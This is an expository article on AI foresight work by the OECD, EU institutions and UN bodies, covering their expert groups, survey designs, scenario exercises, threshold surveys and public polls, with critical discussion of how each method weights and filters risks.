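# AI futures scenarios from the OECD, the EU and UN bodies

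## Who produces these scenarios and how the work is organised

Since 2023 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), the institutions of the European Union and several United Nations bodies have published studies of how artificial intelligence (AI) might develop and what governments should do about it. The studies use expert surveys, written scenarios, trend calculations, economic models and workshops with officials. All three organisations are intergovernmental, meaning their members are states, though the EU also makes binding law. Each has a secretariat, a permanent staff that drafts most of its reports. Few of these reports commit governments to anything, and the extent to which governments have agreed on the wording varies a good deal between reports.

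### The institutions

The OECD, based in Paris, has 38 member countries, most of them wealthy democracies, which use it to compare and coordinate economic and social policy. China, India and Russia are not members. Its highest body is the Council, where the EU and every member country have a seat. The OECD says the Council decides by consensus, so one determined government can hold up a text. The Council can pass decisions that bind members, but on AI it has issued only non-binding recommendations. More than 300 committees and other groups sit below the Council, and the OECD says its secretariat has more than 3,500 people.

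One of those committees, now called the Digital Policy Committee, handles AI through its Working Party on AI Governance, which was set up in March 2022. The working party's members are mainly the national officials who run AI policy in their own countries. According to the OECD, the working party directs the staff of the OECD.AI Policy Observatory, who do the analysis, and a network of outside experts informally advises both.

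The European Commission is the EU's executive. It has one commissioner from each of the 27 member states, and it alone can propose most EU laws. EU citizens elect the European Parliament's 720 members every five years. The Parliament amends and votes on the Commission's proposals together with ministers from the national governments. A regulation that both the Parliament and the ministers pass, such as the AI Act of 2024, is directly binding across the EU. The Commission and the Parliament also do their own foresight, the Commission through its in-house science service, the Joint Research Centre, and the Parliament through a research service that writes for its members. The advice these services publish has no legal force.

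The UN has 193 member states, including China, Russia and nearly every developing country. Each has one vote in the General Assembly, whose resolutions are mostly recommendations. The 15-member Security Council can impose obligations on states. The Secretary-General, who heads the UN secretariat, can appoint advisory panels and appointed one on AI in 2023. Agencies and programmes such as UNESCO and the UN Development Programme have separate governing bodies and budgets, and publish independently.

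### Scenarios, forecasts, scans and surveys

Strategic foresight is the structured study of several possible futures to test present decisions. In *Steering AI's Future*, an OECD paper on governing a fast-changing technology, Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025) write that foresight should widen the range of developments policymakers consider, and that nobody should expect it to "get the future right".

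A scenario describes one possible future, normally without assigning it a probability. *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, which Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026) wrote for the OECD, presents four scenarios. In one of them, "Progress Stalls", the leading AI systems of 2030 are about as capable as those of 2025, and people still have to check the systems' work for invented facts.

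A forecast states what will happen or how likely it is, and can be scored later. In June 2024, experts advising the OECD cited predictions that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI at or above human level across a broad range of tasks, would arrive by 2027. Anyone can check these predictions at the end of 2027, provided they have agreed on what counts as AGI. The OECD's foresight staff planned their own forecasting exercise that summer with the company Hypermind. AI experts would give probabilities for future benefits and risks, and the staff would compare their answers with those of "superforecasters", people with a good forecasting record who need not know much about AI. The OECD (2024) called the exercise experimental because the method was new to it.

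Horizon scanning is a systematic search for early signs of change. The OECD's AI Incidents Monitor is a narrow version that uses machine learning to find and classify reports of AI-related harms and near misses in news media worldwide. Perset and her co-authors concede that relying only on press reports probably gives an incomplete and unrepresentative picture.

An expert survey asks specialists for judgements, such as dates, probabilities or priorities. In 2024 the OECD surveyed 166 members of its expert network about thresholds for advanced AI. These are limits above which extra duties would apply, such as an amount of computing power used in training. According to the OECD (2025), respondents broadly agreed that neither companies nor governments should set the thresholds alone.

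These methods often draw on one another, and a single OECD paper may use all of them. Scenarios are much harder to grade afterwards than forecasts. A forecaster who gave AGI by 2027 a 90% chance will look wrong if it does not arrive by then, but a paper that called four futures plausible will not look wrong if any one of them happens. This also makes scenarios easier for many governments to accept.

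### Ranks of document

Blog posts and working papers, whose authors answer for the content, need the least agreement. Hobbs and colleagues published their scenarios as a working paper, with a notice at the front that it should not be reported as the official view of the OECD or its member countries. Governments still contributed through nine national delegations, which the authors thank for their input. The OECD blog post *How can policymakers manage AI risks under uncertainty?*, by Catherine Régis, Lee Tiedrich and Sarah Bérubé (4 December 2026), has a similar disclaimer.

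Papers take longer to produce when government delegates review them, as *Steering AI's Future* shows. Three staff members wrote it and presented it to two OECD bodies, then circulated it to five more. Delegates sent comments, and the authors thank the US delegation in particular. The Digital Policy Committee approved and declassified the text on 13 December 2024. In OECD usage, declassifying means releasing a document that had previously circulated among governments. The paper came out in February 2025, after delegations had had several chances to object to passages.

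The series name on the cover is a poor guide to whether a paper has official approval. *Steering AI's Future* and the 2026 scenarios are both OECD Artificial Intelligence Papers, numbers 32 and 55. Readers have to look inside for a disclaimer or a note of approval.

A panel report needs agreement only among the panel's members, who usually serve as individuals. Governments do not have to approve the text. The UN's High-level Advisory Body on AI worked this way.

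Texts that governments themselves adopt need the most agreement. The OECD's AI Principles, which member countries adopted in May 2019 and updated in May 2024, consist of five values and five recommendations to governments. The OECD considers them the first intergovernmental standard on AI, and the G20 group of large economies drew its own AI principles from them in June 2019. A text like this sets out how governments and companies should behave, and it has little room for speculation about what AI will be able to do in ten years because every government would have to accept that as well.

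OECD staff and their advisers have used these differences deliberately. In June 2024 they proposed keeping formal publications for subjects where "the full buy-in of OECD members" was worth the effort, and putting exploratory work into blog posts and working papers, which appear faster. In keeping with that proposal, the OECD describes a possible superintelligence by 2030 in a working paper.

### The Expert Group on AI Futures

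The OECD does much of its work on the subject through one advisory group, the Expert Group on AI Futures. The OECD had previously held occasional events on the future of AI, including a January 2022 roundtable with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology on AI by 2032, which the OECD's *AI Futures* lists among the forerunners. The group first met on 13 July 2023. According to the OECD, it then had 54 experts from at least 21 countries, about a third of them women. By June 2024 it had more than 65 experts.

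The group has three co-chairs. Stuart Russell is a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, where he directs a centre for research on AI that stays compatible with human interests. Francesca Rossi leads IBM's work on AI ethics. Michael Schönstein is a German official who was first in the labour ministry and later in the Federal Chancellery. The AI policy staff run the group with the OECD's Strategic Foresight Unit, which is part of the Secretary-General's office.

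In the OECD's announcement, the co-chairs wrote on the eve of the first meeting that they had looked for members with different positions in the current debates about AI. They said expert opinion ran from "a golden age of humanity to an extinction-level risk". The attendance list reflects this range. It includes people from OpenAI, DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta, as well as the AI Now Institute, which criticises the large technology companies, and the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extreme risks from AI. Officials from Britain, Japan, Israel and the European Commission also attended. The group was much narrower geographically. All the institutions on the list are in Europe, North America, Japan, Israel or Australia, and some experts at the meeting warned against an arrangement in which the OECD sets the standards and developing countries follow them.

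The group was due to meet for 90 minutes every six to eight weeks, mostly online. With 65 members, that gives each less than a minute and a half to speak, and in June 2024 several asked for smaller sub-groups. Members also fill in questionnaires and comment on drafts, but their role is advisory. The staff write the reports, and the working party reviews the formal ones.

Meetings follow the Chatham House Rule, under which participants may use what they hear but may not reveal who said it, so the OECD publishes summaries without attribution. This probably makes the discussion franker, but it also makes the summaries harder to assess. At the June 2024 meeting, several members wanted a dedicated workstream on AGI, while another participant said that big technology companies often drive such discussions to help secure funding. Outside readers cannot tell whether anyone on either side had a commercial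 interest in the outcome.

The experts expected this kind of disagreement, and at their first meeting they said they would rather record their differences than force a consensus. When they returned to the problem in November 2024, one of them suggested publishing the distribution of members' opinions instead of a common position. That is fairly easy to do in a survey, but harder in a report that delegates must also approve.

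### The merger with the Global Partnership on AI

The group's institutional home changed at a summit in New Delhi on 3 and 4 July 2024, when the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI) combined with the OECD's AI work under the GPAI name. GPAI had started in 2020 as a separate initiative to connect AI research with policy, with 15 founding members. The OECD (2024) counted 44 countries in the combined body: its own 38 members plus Argentina, Brazil, India, Senegal, Serbia and Singapore. Malta and Saudi Arabia joined in February 2026, bringing the total to 46. The EU also takes part, but China is not a member.

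The merger proposal (OECD, 2024) put all these countries on an equal footing and required consensus of the whole membership to admit new ones. Ministers meet in a GPAI Council and give general direction. A Plenary meets twice a year, endorses policy outputs and approves the programme of work. The OECD still provides the secretariat, and applicants must first adhere to its recommendation on AI, as its *About our work, partnerships and governance* explains. More countries now have a say, but they join on terms that the OECD's members wrote. The effect on the scenarios is small but visible, as three of the nine delegations that Hobbs and colleagues thank, those of Brazil, India and Saudi Arabia, come from outside the OECD.

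The Expert Group continued after the merger with the same co-chairs. At its sixth meeting, held on 14 November 2024 straight after a GPAI plenary, it heard proposals for projects on AI agents, uses of AI that governments should forbid, and safety by design. The members welcomed these but broadly agreed that their advantage lay in foresight methods such as scenarios. They discussed scenarios of what AI systems might become able to do and of how AI might affect particular sectors and groups, such as healthcare, education or children. The 2026 paper covers the first of these topics, AI capabilities.

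It is less clear whether the group is still at work in late 2026. The OECD's *AI Futures* describes the group's aims in the present tense, and the OECD's website still had AI Futures on its menu in December 2026. But the latest meeting listed in the OECD's *AI Risk & Accountability* is the seventh, and the group would have met more than twenty times by now if it had kept to its planned schedule. When ministers met in New Delhi in February 2026, GPAI (2026) named key projects that included analysis of AI agents, a policy toolkit and a study of AI in agriculture, but no scenario exercise. Most likely, the group still exists but meets far less often than it did in its first year.

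### Main exercises, 2023 to 2026

- **July 2023:** The OECD Expert Group on AI Futures holds its first meeting.
- **September 2023:** The group discusses early results of its survey on future benefits, risks and policies, as the OECD's *Expert Group on AI Futures Meeting 2 Summary* (2024) records.
- **October 2023:** The UN Secretary-General sets up the High-level Advisory Body on AI.
- **September 2024:** The Advisory Body publishes its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity*.
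- **By November 2024:** The OECD's Global Strategy Group uses the Expert Group's scenarios to discuss the future of global AI governance.
- **November 2024:** The survey's priorities appear in the OECD's *Assessing potential future artificial intelligence risks, benefits and policy imperatives* (2024).
- **May 2025:** The UN Development Programme devotes its *Human Development Report* to AI.
- **June 2025:** The OECD releases a trial version of its AI Capability Indicators, nine scales that compare AI with human abilities.
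- **June 2025:** The European Commission's Joint Research Centre publishes its *Generative AI Outlook Report*.
- **August 2025:** The UN General Assembly creates an independent scientific panel on AI.
- **February 2026:** The OECD publishes four scenarios for AI capabilities in 2030.

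## The OECD survey that ranked future benefits, risks and policies

The Expert Group on AI Futures began with a survey of its members, which opened in August 2023. OECD staff asked them which future benefits and risks of AI mattered most, which policies would help, and how much governments could achieve on each. Staff used the early answers to prepare scenarios that autumn, and in November 2024 the OECD published a report drawing on the work.

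### How the survey worked

Staff compiled the items from OECD research and from earlier events and roundtables. The group discussed the plan at its first meeting, and members then commented on a draft list. The OECD sent out a questionnaire with 131 items: 43 risks, 21 benefits and 67 "solutions", mostly policies. Members rated each item on two scales from 0 to 10, so a full response required 262 ratings. Some members complained about the length and thought a wider audience would need a shorter version.

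On the importance scale, members rated from 0 to 10 how much governments should focus on an item. A 0 meant the item had no importance for governments and the international community, a 2 meant it was marginally important, and a 4 meant it was somewhat important. A 6 meant it was important but not among the most important, an 8 meant it was among the most important, and a 10 meant it was the most important issue of all. Members were instructed to consider both the size of the possible effects and their probability.

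Combining size and probability in one number shortens a long questionnaire, but it loses information. Suppose an expert is certain that AI-written scam emails will do a moderate amount of harm, and sees a 1 in 50 chance of an accident that would do fifty times as much. The expected harm is the same, so she might give both items an 8. A government would want to tell the two apart, because it would handle a certain, moderate harm very differently from an unlikely disaster.

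The actionability scale measured how much a group of like-minded countries could achieve, assuming they had the political will. Members were to consider feasibility, complexity, technical ability and money, and to think 10 to 20 years ahead. A 0 meant that governments had no meaningful way to reduce the risk, secure the benefit or carry out the policy, even together. A 5 meant that their success might be partial or uncertain, or require unusually large resources or a high level of global collaboration. A 10 meant that like-minded governments could be nearly certain of almost complete success without anyone else's help.

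The scale assumes political will, which raises the score of measures that governments could carry out but probably won't. It also counts only like-minded countries, presumably the OECD's members and close partners, which lowers the score of anything that depends on other states. Even an excellent treaty could hardly get a 10 if it needed China's signature.

Staff sorted the items into four groups by plotting them on a chart with one scale on each axis. They later renamed three of the groups.

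| Importance | Actionability | Original name | Later name |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | Low-hanging fruit | Policy opportunities |
| High | Low | Dedicated attention needed | Heightened attention needed |
| Low | High | Nice to haves | Nice to haves |
| Low | Low | Not worth it | Not high priority |

Staff also calculated the variance of each item's ratings, because an item's position on the chart doesn't show how far members agreed on it. Variance is the average squared distance of the ratings from their mean. An item has a mean of 6 whether every member gives it a 6 or half give it a 10 and half give it a 2, but the variance is 0 in the first case and 16 in the second. Staff suggested that items with high variance might be good subjects for debate.

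The OECD's *The future of artificial intelligence* (2024), a chapter of its Digital Economy Outlook, reports that members of the expert group rated loss of control both among the most important risks and among the least important. Loss of control means that people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. The split probably reflects the group's wider dispute over AGI. The same members ranked the lack of robust methods for aligning AI systems with human values among the most important risks. That risk could get high ratings from people on both sides, because an expert who dismisses the idea of AI escaping human control may still worry about a recruitment system that learns to discriminate.

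### The actionability filter

When the group met in September 2023, Hamish Hobbs of the OECD's Strategic Foresight Unit explained how staff had then narrowed the list. They had taken the items in the top 20% for importance and kept those that were also in the top half for actionability. The importance cut would have left 26 items if staff applied it to all 131, or about 13 if they applied it only to the 64 risks and benefits, which were the subject of the futures Hobbs presented.

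Staff drew six features of desirable futures and six of undesirable ones from the items that remained. The desirable futures have controls on the training and deployment of high-risk models, strong technical tools for safe and ethical AI, and international cooperation. The benefits of AI are widely distributed, controls prevent excessive concentrations of power, and the public and civil society have strong oversight. Five of the undesirable features are roughly the reverse of these, such as a "race to the bottom" between countries on safety and ethics. The sixth is frequent misuse of AI by malicious actors. Nearly everything on the two lists concerns how people govern AI and who gains from it, and neither list includes a particular scientific breakthrough or catastrophe.

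An example with invented ratings shows what the filter can remove. A hypothetical survey has 20 items, so four make the top 20% for importance, and any actionability score above 5 counts as the top half. The table lists those four items and one that fell outside the top 20%.

| Invented item | Importance (invented) | Actionability (invented) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military AI systems start a war by accident | 9.3 | 3.0 | Out, low actionability |
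| AI-run cyberattacks cut off electricity | 8.6 | 6.2 | In |
| Deepfakes decide national elections | 8.1 | 6.8 | In |
| Three companies control all advanced AI | 7.9 | 5.6 | In |
| Chatbots give poor medical advice | 6.0 | 8.5 | Out, not in top 20% for importance |

The accidental war has the highest importance rating of all 20 items but still drops out, because members doubt that like-minded governments could do much about it. The scenarios would then cover power cuts, deepfakes and monopolies but not war. An item that half the members rated 10 and half rated 2 would drop out even earlier, because its mean of 6 is too low for the top 20%. A filter like this therefore tends to exclude risks that look hard to reduce and risks that experts dispute.

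The filter is defensible, because staff wanted scenarios that would help the group find policies to bring about the good futures and avoid the bad ones, and discussing something nobody can influence may not produce any. But the actionability scores were members' impressions before they had worked through any scenarios. Scenario exercises are meant partly to reveal options that people had not thought of, and the filter excluded the risks for which new options would have been most useful.

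Several members made a related point at the September meeting, saying that a low actionability score showed only that action seemed difficult, not that the issue was a low priority. The secretariat promised to make this clear in its reports, but the filter used for the first scenarios had already treated low actionability as low priority. The filter seems to have had less influence on the later report, which the OECD described in June 2024 as covering the ten "most important" benefits, risks and policy options, without mentioning actionability.

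### What members said about the early results

Risks scored somewhat higher than benefits. Some members said this was because people favour what they already know and can easily grasp AI safety. They thought the same tendency would make it hard for any survey to get people to look far ahead, and suggested that the OECD write a few visions of the future to help.

The membership of the group may also explain the result. The September meeting included Yoshua Bengio, Toby Ord and Sean Ó hÉigeartaigh, who have all worked on extreme risks from AI, and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, which concentrates on harms that AI is already causing. All four study risks professionally, though they disagree about which ones matter. The questionnaire also had twice as many risks as benefits, so about twice as many risks as benefits would have reached the top 20% even if members had rated both equally.

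Another complaint was that the survey focused much less on the speed of change than on its impact. Governments have time to retrain workers if AI displaces them over twenty years, but displacing the same number over two years may overwhelm the training system. The importance scale did not rate speed separately. Staff replied that they would run forecasting exercises that focused more on dates.

Members also pointed out that any estimate of AI's effects depends on how much the forecaster expects individuals and institutions to learn and adapt. Those who expect more adaptation will predict less damage, and the survey did not ask respondents what they had assumed. Others wanted funding and adoption rated separately from actionability, because a feasible policy can still fail if no one pays for it or if cities and businesses don't take it up.

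On some matters the group largely agreed. The early results converged on controlling dangerous models while also limiting concentrations of power. In discussion, members seemed to agree that a full ban on advanced AI would do harm and that more controlled release might help. The OECD's 2024 chapter lists the five solutions that members agreed were most important:

- liability rules for harm caused by AI
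- a requirement that AI systems disclose that they are AI when they interact with people
- research on evaluating AI systems and preventing accidents and misuse
- "red lines", such as laws against certain uses or outputs
- controlled training and deployment of high-risk models and systems

According to the OECD, moratoriums or bans on advanced AI had less support, as did international declarations on the risks of AGI.

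### The thirty priorities of November 2024

By June 2024 the list had shrunk from 131 items to 125, with 21 benefits, 38 risks and 66 policy options. Staff had planned two reports, one on benefits and risks and one on solutions, but wrote only one. Members received a draft for comment, and the Working Party on AI Governance was then to review it. The OECD published *Assessing potential future artificial intelligence risks, benefits and policy imperatives* on 14 November 2024, more than a year after the survey opened. The report lists ten priorities in each of the three categories and reviews what governments were already doing and where gaps remained.

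The OECD's *AI's potential futures*, a web summary of the report, lists all thirty. The benefits are:

- faster scientific breakthroughs, for example in drug discovery and materials science
- economic growth and higher productivity
- less poverty and inequality, if countries share the gains widely
- progress on global challenges such as climate change
- better decision-making and forecasting
- better production and distribution of information
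- better healthcare and education, through treatment and teaching that suit the individual
- better jobs, as AI takes over repetitive and dangerous tasks
- more power for citizens and civil society, who can use AI to monitor governments
- more transparent and accountable institutions

The risks are:

- more sophisticated cyberattacks, which also need less expertise
- manipulation and disinformation, including deepfakes
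- races between companies or countries that put speed ahead of safety
- AI systems with objectives that do not match human intentions and values
- excessive concentration of power in a few companies and countries
- incidents and disasters in critical systems, such as hospitals, financial markets and electricity supply
- invasive surveillance and loss of privacy
- governments that cannot keep up with technological change
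- opaque systems, which make it hard to find and correct harmful behaviour
- greater inequality within and between countries

The policy actions are:

- clear rules, especially on liability for harm
- restrictions or bans on harmful uses
- disclosure of how developers built and tested their systems
- risk management throughout a system's life
- cooperation between governments to reduce competitive races
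- investment in AI safety research
- preparing workers for disruption
- a stronger role for civil society
- measures against excessive concentration of power
- policies aimed at particular benefits, such as incentives for AI in healthcare

The items in each list are numbered, but the web summary does not present the numbers as a ranking. It also gives no scores or response counts. The group had 54 experts when it first met, so even if everyone had answered, the averages would have covered only about fifty people. Unlike the UN bodies that have also surveyed the public, the OECD put these questions only to its own experts.

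The report has ten entries in each category, but the longer lists they came from differed in size. If each entry matches one item on those lists, nearly half of the 21 benefits became priorities, compared with about a quarter of the 38 risks and fewer than one in six of the 66 policy options. Inequality is on both the benefit and risk lists, since AI could narrow or widen it, and power concentration and competitive races are on both the risk and policy lists.

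Of the five solutions that members favoured in 2023, liability, red lines and safety research are on the final list. Disclosure is also there, but the entry now concerns how developers built and tested a system, and in the web summary it doesn't include telling people that they are dealing with AI. Controlled training and deployment of high-risk models, which was also the first of the desirable futures, is not listed by name, and the nearest entry is risk management. The published summaries do not explain the changes. Staff may have merged overlapping items, or the changes may have come from the experts' comments or the review by government delegates.

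According to the OECD's web summary, which has a disclaimer saying that its opinions are the authors' own, governments should explicitly ban red-line uses of AI. A trade-press notice, DataGuidance's *International*, describes the action as considering approaches to "restrict or prevent" certain systems. If that wording follows the formal report, delegates reviewed a more cautious text than the one on the OECD's website.

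Misaligned objectives is the closest of the ten risks to loss of control, which has no separate entry. The OECD gives the example of a system that screens job applications and repeats past discrimination, then adds that there could be catastrophic consequences. Both sides of the 2023 split could probably accept this wording.

### Proposals for recording disagreement

At the September 2023 meeting, members suggested repeating the survey later to see whether opinions had changed, and discussing why ratings differed on the items with high variance. They also pointed to the Oxford Process, in which scholars debate a scientific controversy until they agree on a fair description of their disagreement.

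The OECD took up these ideas only in part. Staff said they would consider whether repeating the survey was feasible and useful, and the summaries of the June and November 2024 meetings do not mention a second round. Staff did not commit to the Oxford Process, but they promised to send members drafts so that everyone could check that the debates were fairly described, and they sent out the draft report in 2024. On discussing the causes of disagreement, the co-chairs and staff proposed in June 2024 that the group examine some of its disputes in detail, giving loss of control as an example.

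The November 2024 suggestion to publish the distribution of answers went furthest. The OECD and outside researchers were already working on a survey that would do this.

### The survey on thresholds

At the June 2024 meeting, one member suggested asking a wider set of experts about AI safety, including the thresholds at which extra duties would apply. This member particularly wanted to include academics and civil society, because governments already consulted industry regularly. Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) report the results in *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*. They invited 268 members of the OECD's expert network and 111 researchers from outside it. After three deadline extensions, 166 of those invited (43.8%) had taken part, and 116 of them had finished the survey. Academia, civil society, the public sector and the private sector each made up between a fifth and just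 over a quarter of the respondents. Two-thirds lived in the United States, the United Kingdom, France or Canada.

Respondents rated their agreement with 98 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). The statements covered four main kinds of threshold. A training compute threshold is an amount of computing power used to train a model, and a risk threshold is a combination of the probability and severity of harm. Capability thresholds depend on what a model can do and whether there are adequate safeguards. Red lines are capabilities that would be unacceptable whatever the safeguards.

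Respondents agreed most strongly that outsiders should be able to verify thresholds (an average of 1.56), and almost as strongly that conflicts of interest can influence how thresholds are set (1.54). They opposed letting AI companies set thresholds alone (−1.43, the lowest average) much more strongly than letting governments do so (−0.42).

Schuett and colleagues measured disagreement by the standard deviation. The most disputed statement, that some thresholds should depend on training compute, had a standard deviation of 0.97. It would have been 2 if half the respondents had strongly agreed and half had strongly disagreed, so even on this statement the experts were far from splitting into two opposed camps. Other disputed statements concerned separate thresholds for open models, which anyone can download, and pausing development when a model crosses a capability threshold.

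Some of the disagreement was between private-sector respondents and the rest. Private-sector respondents leaned slightly against using training compute to select systems for closer scrutiny (−0.17), while the others clearly favoured it (0.79). Both groups thought a company should notify an independent public body when a model exceeds a capability threshold, but private-sector support was weaker (0.5, compared with 1.33). Only about a fifth of respondents worked in the private sector, so the exact size of these gaps is uncertain. An average for the whole group would have hidden these differences, and the anonymous meeting summaries cannot show them.

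Alongside the survey, the OECD ran a public consultation from July to October 2024, titled *Seeking your views public consultation on risk thresholds for advanced AI systems*. It drew 45 participants and had six open questions, including how suitable compute thresholds were and what duties should follow when a system exceeds a limit. Twenty-five participants said compute is an imperfect proxy for risk, and 26 said governments should combine compute thresholds with other kinds of threshold. Three thought compute thresholds were enough by themselves, and four strongly opposed them.

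Schuett and colleagues acknowledge that their study may have suggested that thresholds were a good idea, because it included 98 statements about how to design them but never asked directly whether they were worth having. Members of the Expert Group raised the same issue when they saw preliminary results in November 2024. According to the OECD, the members compared thresholds to speed limits, which make sense where the danger rises substantially above a certain value, and said that not every AI risk behaves like that. They also distinguished the risk a society is willing to tolerate, which is a value judgement, from the risk a system poses, which researchers can try to measure. OECD staff and the UK AI Security Institute brought experts together to continue the discussion at the AI Action Summit in February 2025, according to the OECD's *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*.

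The August 2025 paper gives the number of respondents for each statement and the percentage who chose each answer. The OECD did not publish the 2023 results this way, so readers cannot tell whether the group was evenly split on loss of control or only a few members disagreed with the rest.

### The forecasting exercise with Hypermind

The OECD seems to have set up the forecasting exercise with Hypermind in response to the complaint about speed. It asked for probabilities for the benefits and risks that the Expert Group had identified, and expected the answers to show how far experts' views differed. In June 2024, it told members that they would receive invitations in July.

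Asking for probabilities addresses the main weakness of the importance scale, because an expert who gives an accident a 2% chance by 2035 is estimating its likelihood and timing separately from its severity. If experts and superforecasters gave very different probabilities, policymakers would also learn that specialist knowledge was changing the answer, though not which group was right. The OECD's summary of the group's November 2024 meeting, held four months after the invitations were due, covers the thresholds survey in some detail but contains no results from the forecasting exercise.

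## UN surveys of experts and the public

The OECD mostly questioned its own experts, while the UN has put questions about AI to wider groups in four surveys since 2024. Two were polls of AI experts that supplied figures for *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), a report by the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI. In the third, officials, campaigners, business people and academics compared AI with dangers such as war and pandemics. The fourth was a poll of the general public. Only the third seems to have had a second round, which the UN published in September 2026.

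| Survey | Dates | Respondents | Recruitment | Period asked about |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Risk Global Pulse Check | May 2024 | 348 AI experts | Invitations through UN contacts | 18 months |
| Opportunity scan | August 2024 | 121 experts | Invitations through UN contacts | Three years |
| Global Risk Report, first round | February to May 2024 | 1,111 officials, risk experts and others | Invitations to selected groups | Up to 2050 |
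| Human Development Report survey | November 2024 to January 2025 | 21,214 members of the public | Mostly telephone, with quotas | The next year, for expected use of AI |

### What the Pulse Check measured

The office of the UN's technology envoy ran the AI Risk Global Pulse Check from 13 to 25 May 2024, at the Advisory Body's request. It invited people from its own contacts and the Advisory Body's, including experts who had attended the body's workshops. While the poll was open, it invited more people, particularly from regions underrepresented in AI debates, some of them referred by earlier respondents. The 348 respondents came from 68 countries and answered in a personal capacity.

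The Advisory Body called this a "strong, balanced global sample". It was fairly balanced between men and women, and half the respondents came from outside the UN's Western European and Others Group, which includes the United States. But that group has only 29 of the UN's 193 members, and the sample included 72 Americans and 14 Chinese. The sample was also not balanced by opinion, and experts already in touch with a body that recommends AI governance are probably more likely than others to think that AI needs governing. A random sample of 348 would have a margin of error of about five percentage points, but this sample was not random, so that figure doesn't apply. The Advisory Body doesn't report how many invitations were sent, so the response rate is unknown.

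The main question was how concerned respondents were that existing or new harms from AI would become "substantially more serious and/or widespread" in the next 18 months. Of the respondents, 31% were very concerned, 40% concerned, 18% somewhat concerned, 9% slightly concerned and 2% not concerned. The Advisory Body combined the top two answers and reported that 7 in 10 experts were concerned or very concerned. Including those who were somewhat concerned would have raised the figure to 89%.

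These figures give the share of respondents who are concerned, not the probability or severity of the harm. The poll would show 100% concern if every respondent saw a 10% chance of much worse harm and found that worrying, and it would show the same if they were all certain of it. Likewise, an expert who fears more online fraud counts the same as one who fears a war.

Respondents then rated their concern about 14 kinds of harm. Damage to the information people rely on, for example through disinformation, ranked first, with 78% concerned or very concerned. Use of AI by states in armed conflict followed at 75%, inequality in who controls and owns AI at 74%, and malicious use by criminals, terrorists and other non-state actors at 72%. Concern was lowest for unintended autonomous actions by AI systems, such as loss of human control (42%), and unintended interactions among AI systems (38%).

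The low figure for loss of control covers only the 18 months to November 2025, so it does not show that experts thought it unlikely in the long run. An expert who expected humans to lose control of AI in 2030 could still have answered "not concerned". A survey outside the UN shows how much the time frame can matter. The World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2026* (2026) draws on a survey of more than 1,300 experts, who considered risks over several periods. According to Arab News' *Geoeconomic confrontation tops global risks in 2026*, harmful outcomes of AI ranked 30th over two years but fifth over ten.

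The Pulse Check also asked whether AI would develop and spread faster over the next 18 months than in the previous three months. Of the experts, 74% expected technical change to accelerate and 89% expected adoption to accelerate. These answers are closer to forecasts, but nobody can score them properly because the question did not define pace. An expert might count new models, benchmark results or users, and one big release could distort a baseline of only three months.

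### Differences by region, sex and expertise

Respondents from outside the Western group were more concerned about 12 of the 14 harms. One of the largest gaps was over unintended autonomous actions, which averaged 3.28 on the five-point scale outside the Western group and 2.95 within it, even though concern about losing control of AI is often associated with researchers in California and Britain. Concern about state use of AI in armed conflict averaged 4.45 among Africans, 4.43 among Latin Americans and 4.03 in the Western group, though there were only 30 Latin Americans.

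Differences between men and women were often larger. Women were more concerned about all 14 harms, and the gap reached 0.63 points for human rights violations and 0.60 for discrimination. A poll with the same mix of countries but fewer women would therefore have found less concern.

Gender also complicates the comparison by profession. The 127 respondents with experience of training or developing AI had slightly lower overall concern than the other 221 (3.95 against 4.00), but about two-thirds of the technical group were men, compared with about half of the others. Men with technical experience were slightly more concerned than other men (3.89 against 3.82), while women with technical experience were slightly less concerned than other women (4.07 against 4.17). If the technical group had had the same proportion of women as the others, its average would have been about 3.98, almost the same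 as theirs. The technical group was still somewhat less concerned about most of the individual harms.

The UN High-level Advisory Body on AI concluded from these splits that an unrepresentative group could set an agenda that misses other people's concerns. Of the 188 people who gave usable answers to an open question about who was most at risk, 46 named the global South and 43 named marginalised communities.

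### The opportunity scan

The same UN office ran the opportunity scan from 9 to 21 August 2024, a few weeks before the Advisory Body published its report. It used the same contacts, plus those of two UN bodies that work on telecommunications and trade. It invited more than 1,000 people and 121 answered, a response rate of at most 12%. The questionnaire asked for examples and case studies, so people who knew of a promising project had more reason to reply.

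Respondents rated how much AI would directly contribute to economic activity, science and most of the UN's Sustainable Development Goals over the next three years. The scale ran from 1 (no positive impact) to 5 (transformative positive impact). Respondents who knew about poorer countries gave separate ratings for those countries.

| Expected contribution of AI in three years | Richer countries | Poorer countries |
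|---|---|---|
| Faster scientific discovery | 3.25 | 2.29 |
| More economic activity | 2.96 | 2.40 |
| Health | 2.75 | 2.09 |
| Education | 2.67 | 2.11 |
| Gender equality | 1.60 | 1.43 |
| Less inequality | 1.53 | 1.47 |

On this scale, 3 means "positive impact" and 2 means "minor positive impact", so even this group expected only modest help for poorer countries. The scan covered only benefits, and its scale had no option for harm. An expert who thought AI would make inequality much worse had to give a 1, the same score as an expert who thought it would make no difference. The averages for inequality are close to the minimum, and the experts' true opinion may be lower still. In the Pulse Check, where people could express concern, inequality ranked near the top.

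In the scan's one forecasting question, respondents gave the date by which they thought a major impact was 50% likely. The charts in the report's annex show the ratings but not these dates.

### AI among 28 global risks

The first *Global Risk Report* (United Nations, 2024) used a survey from that year to compare AI with 27 other risks. The UN sent the questionnaire by personal link to people with professional experience of risk and told them they needed no special knowledge of any particular one. It received 1,786 responses and kept 1,111. Most of those it discarded were less than 53% complete. Academics and other risk experts made up 39% of the final sample and civil society groups 35%. The sample also included 83 official respondents from UN member states. The report has 2024 in its title but came out around the start of July 2025, more than a year after respondents answered the survey,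 when the National University of Singapore's *Global risk vulnerabilities an alarming concern* (2025) announced its findings.

Respondents rated from 1 to 7 how likely each risk was to harm a large part of humanity by 2050, and how severe the effects would be. Unlike the OECD, the UN collected these ratings separately, then combined them into an importance score. Negative outcomes of AI and other frontier technologies came 17th with 31.0, only 1.6 points behind the 10th risk. Failure to act on climate change came first with 37.2, and events in space, such as solar storms, came last with 23.4.

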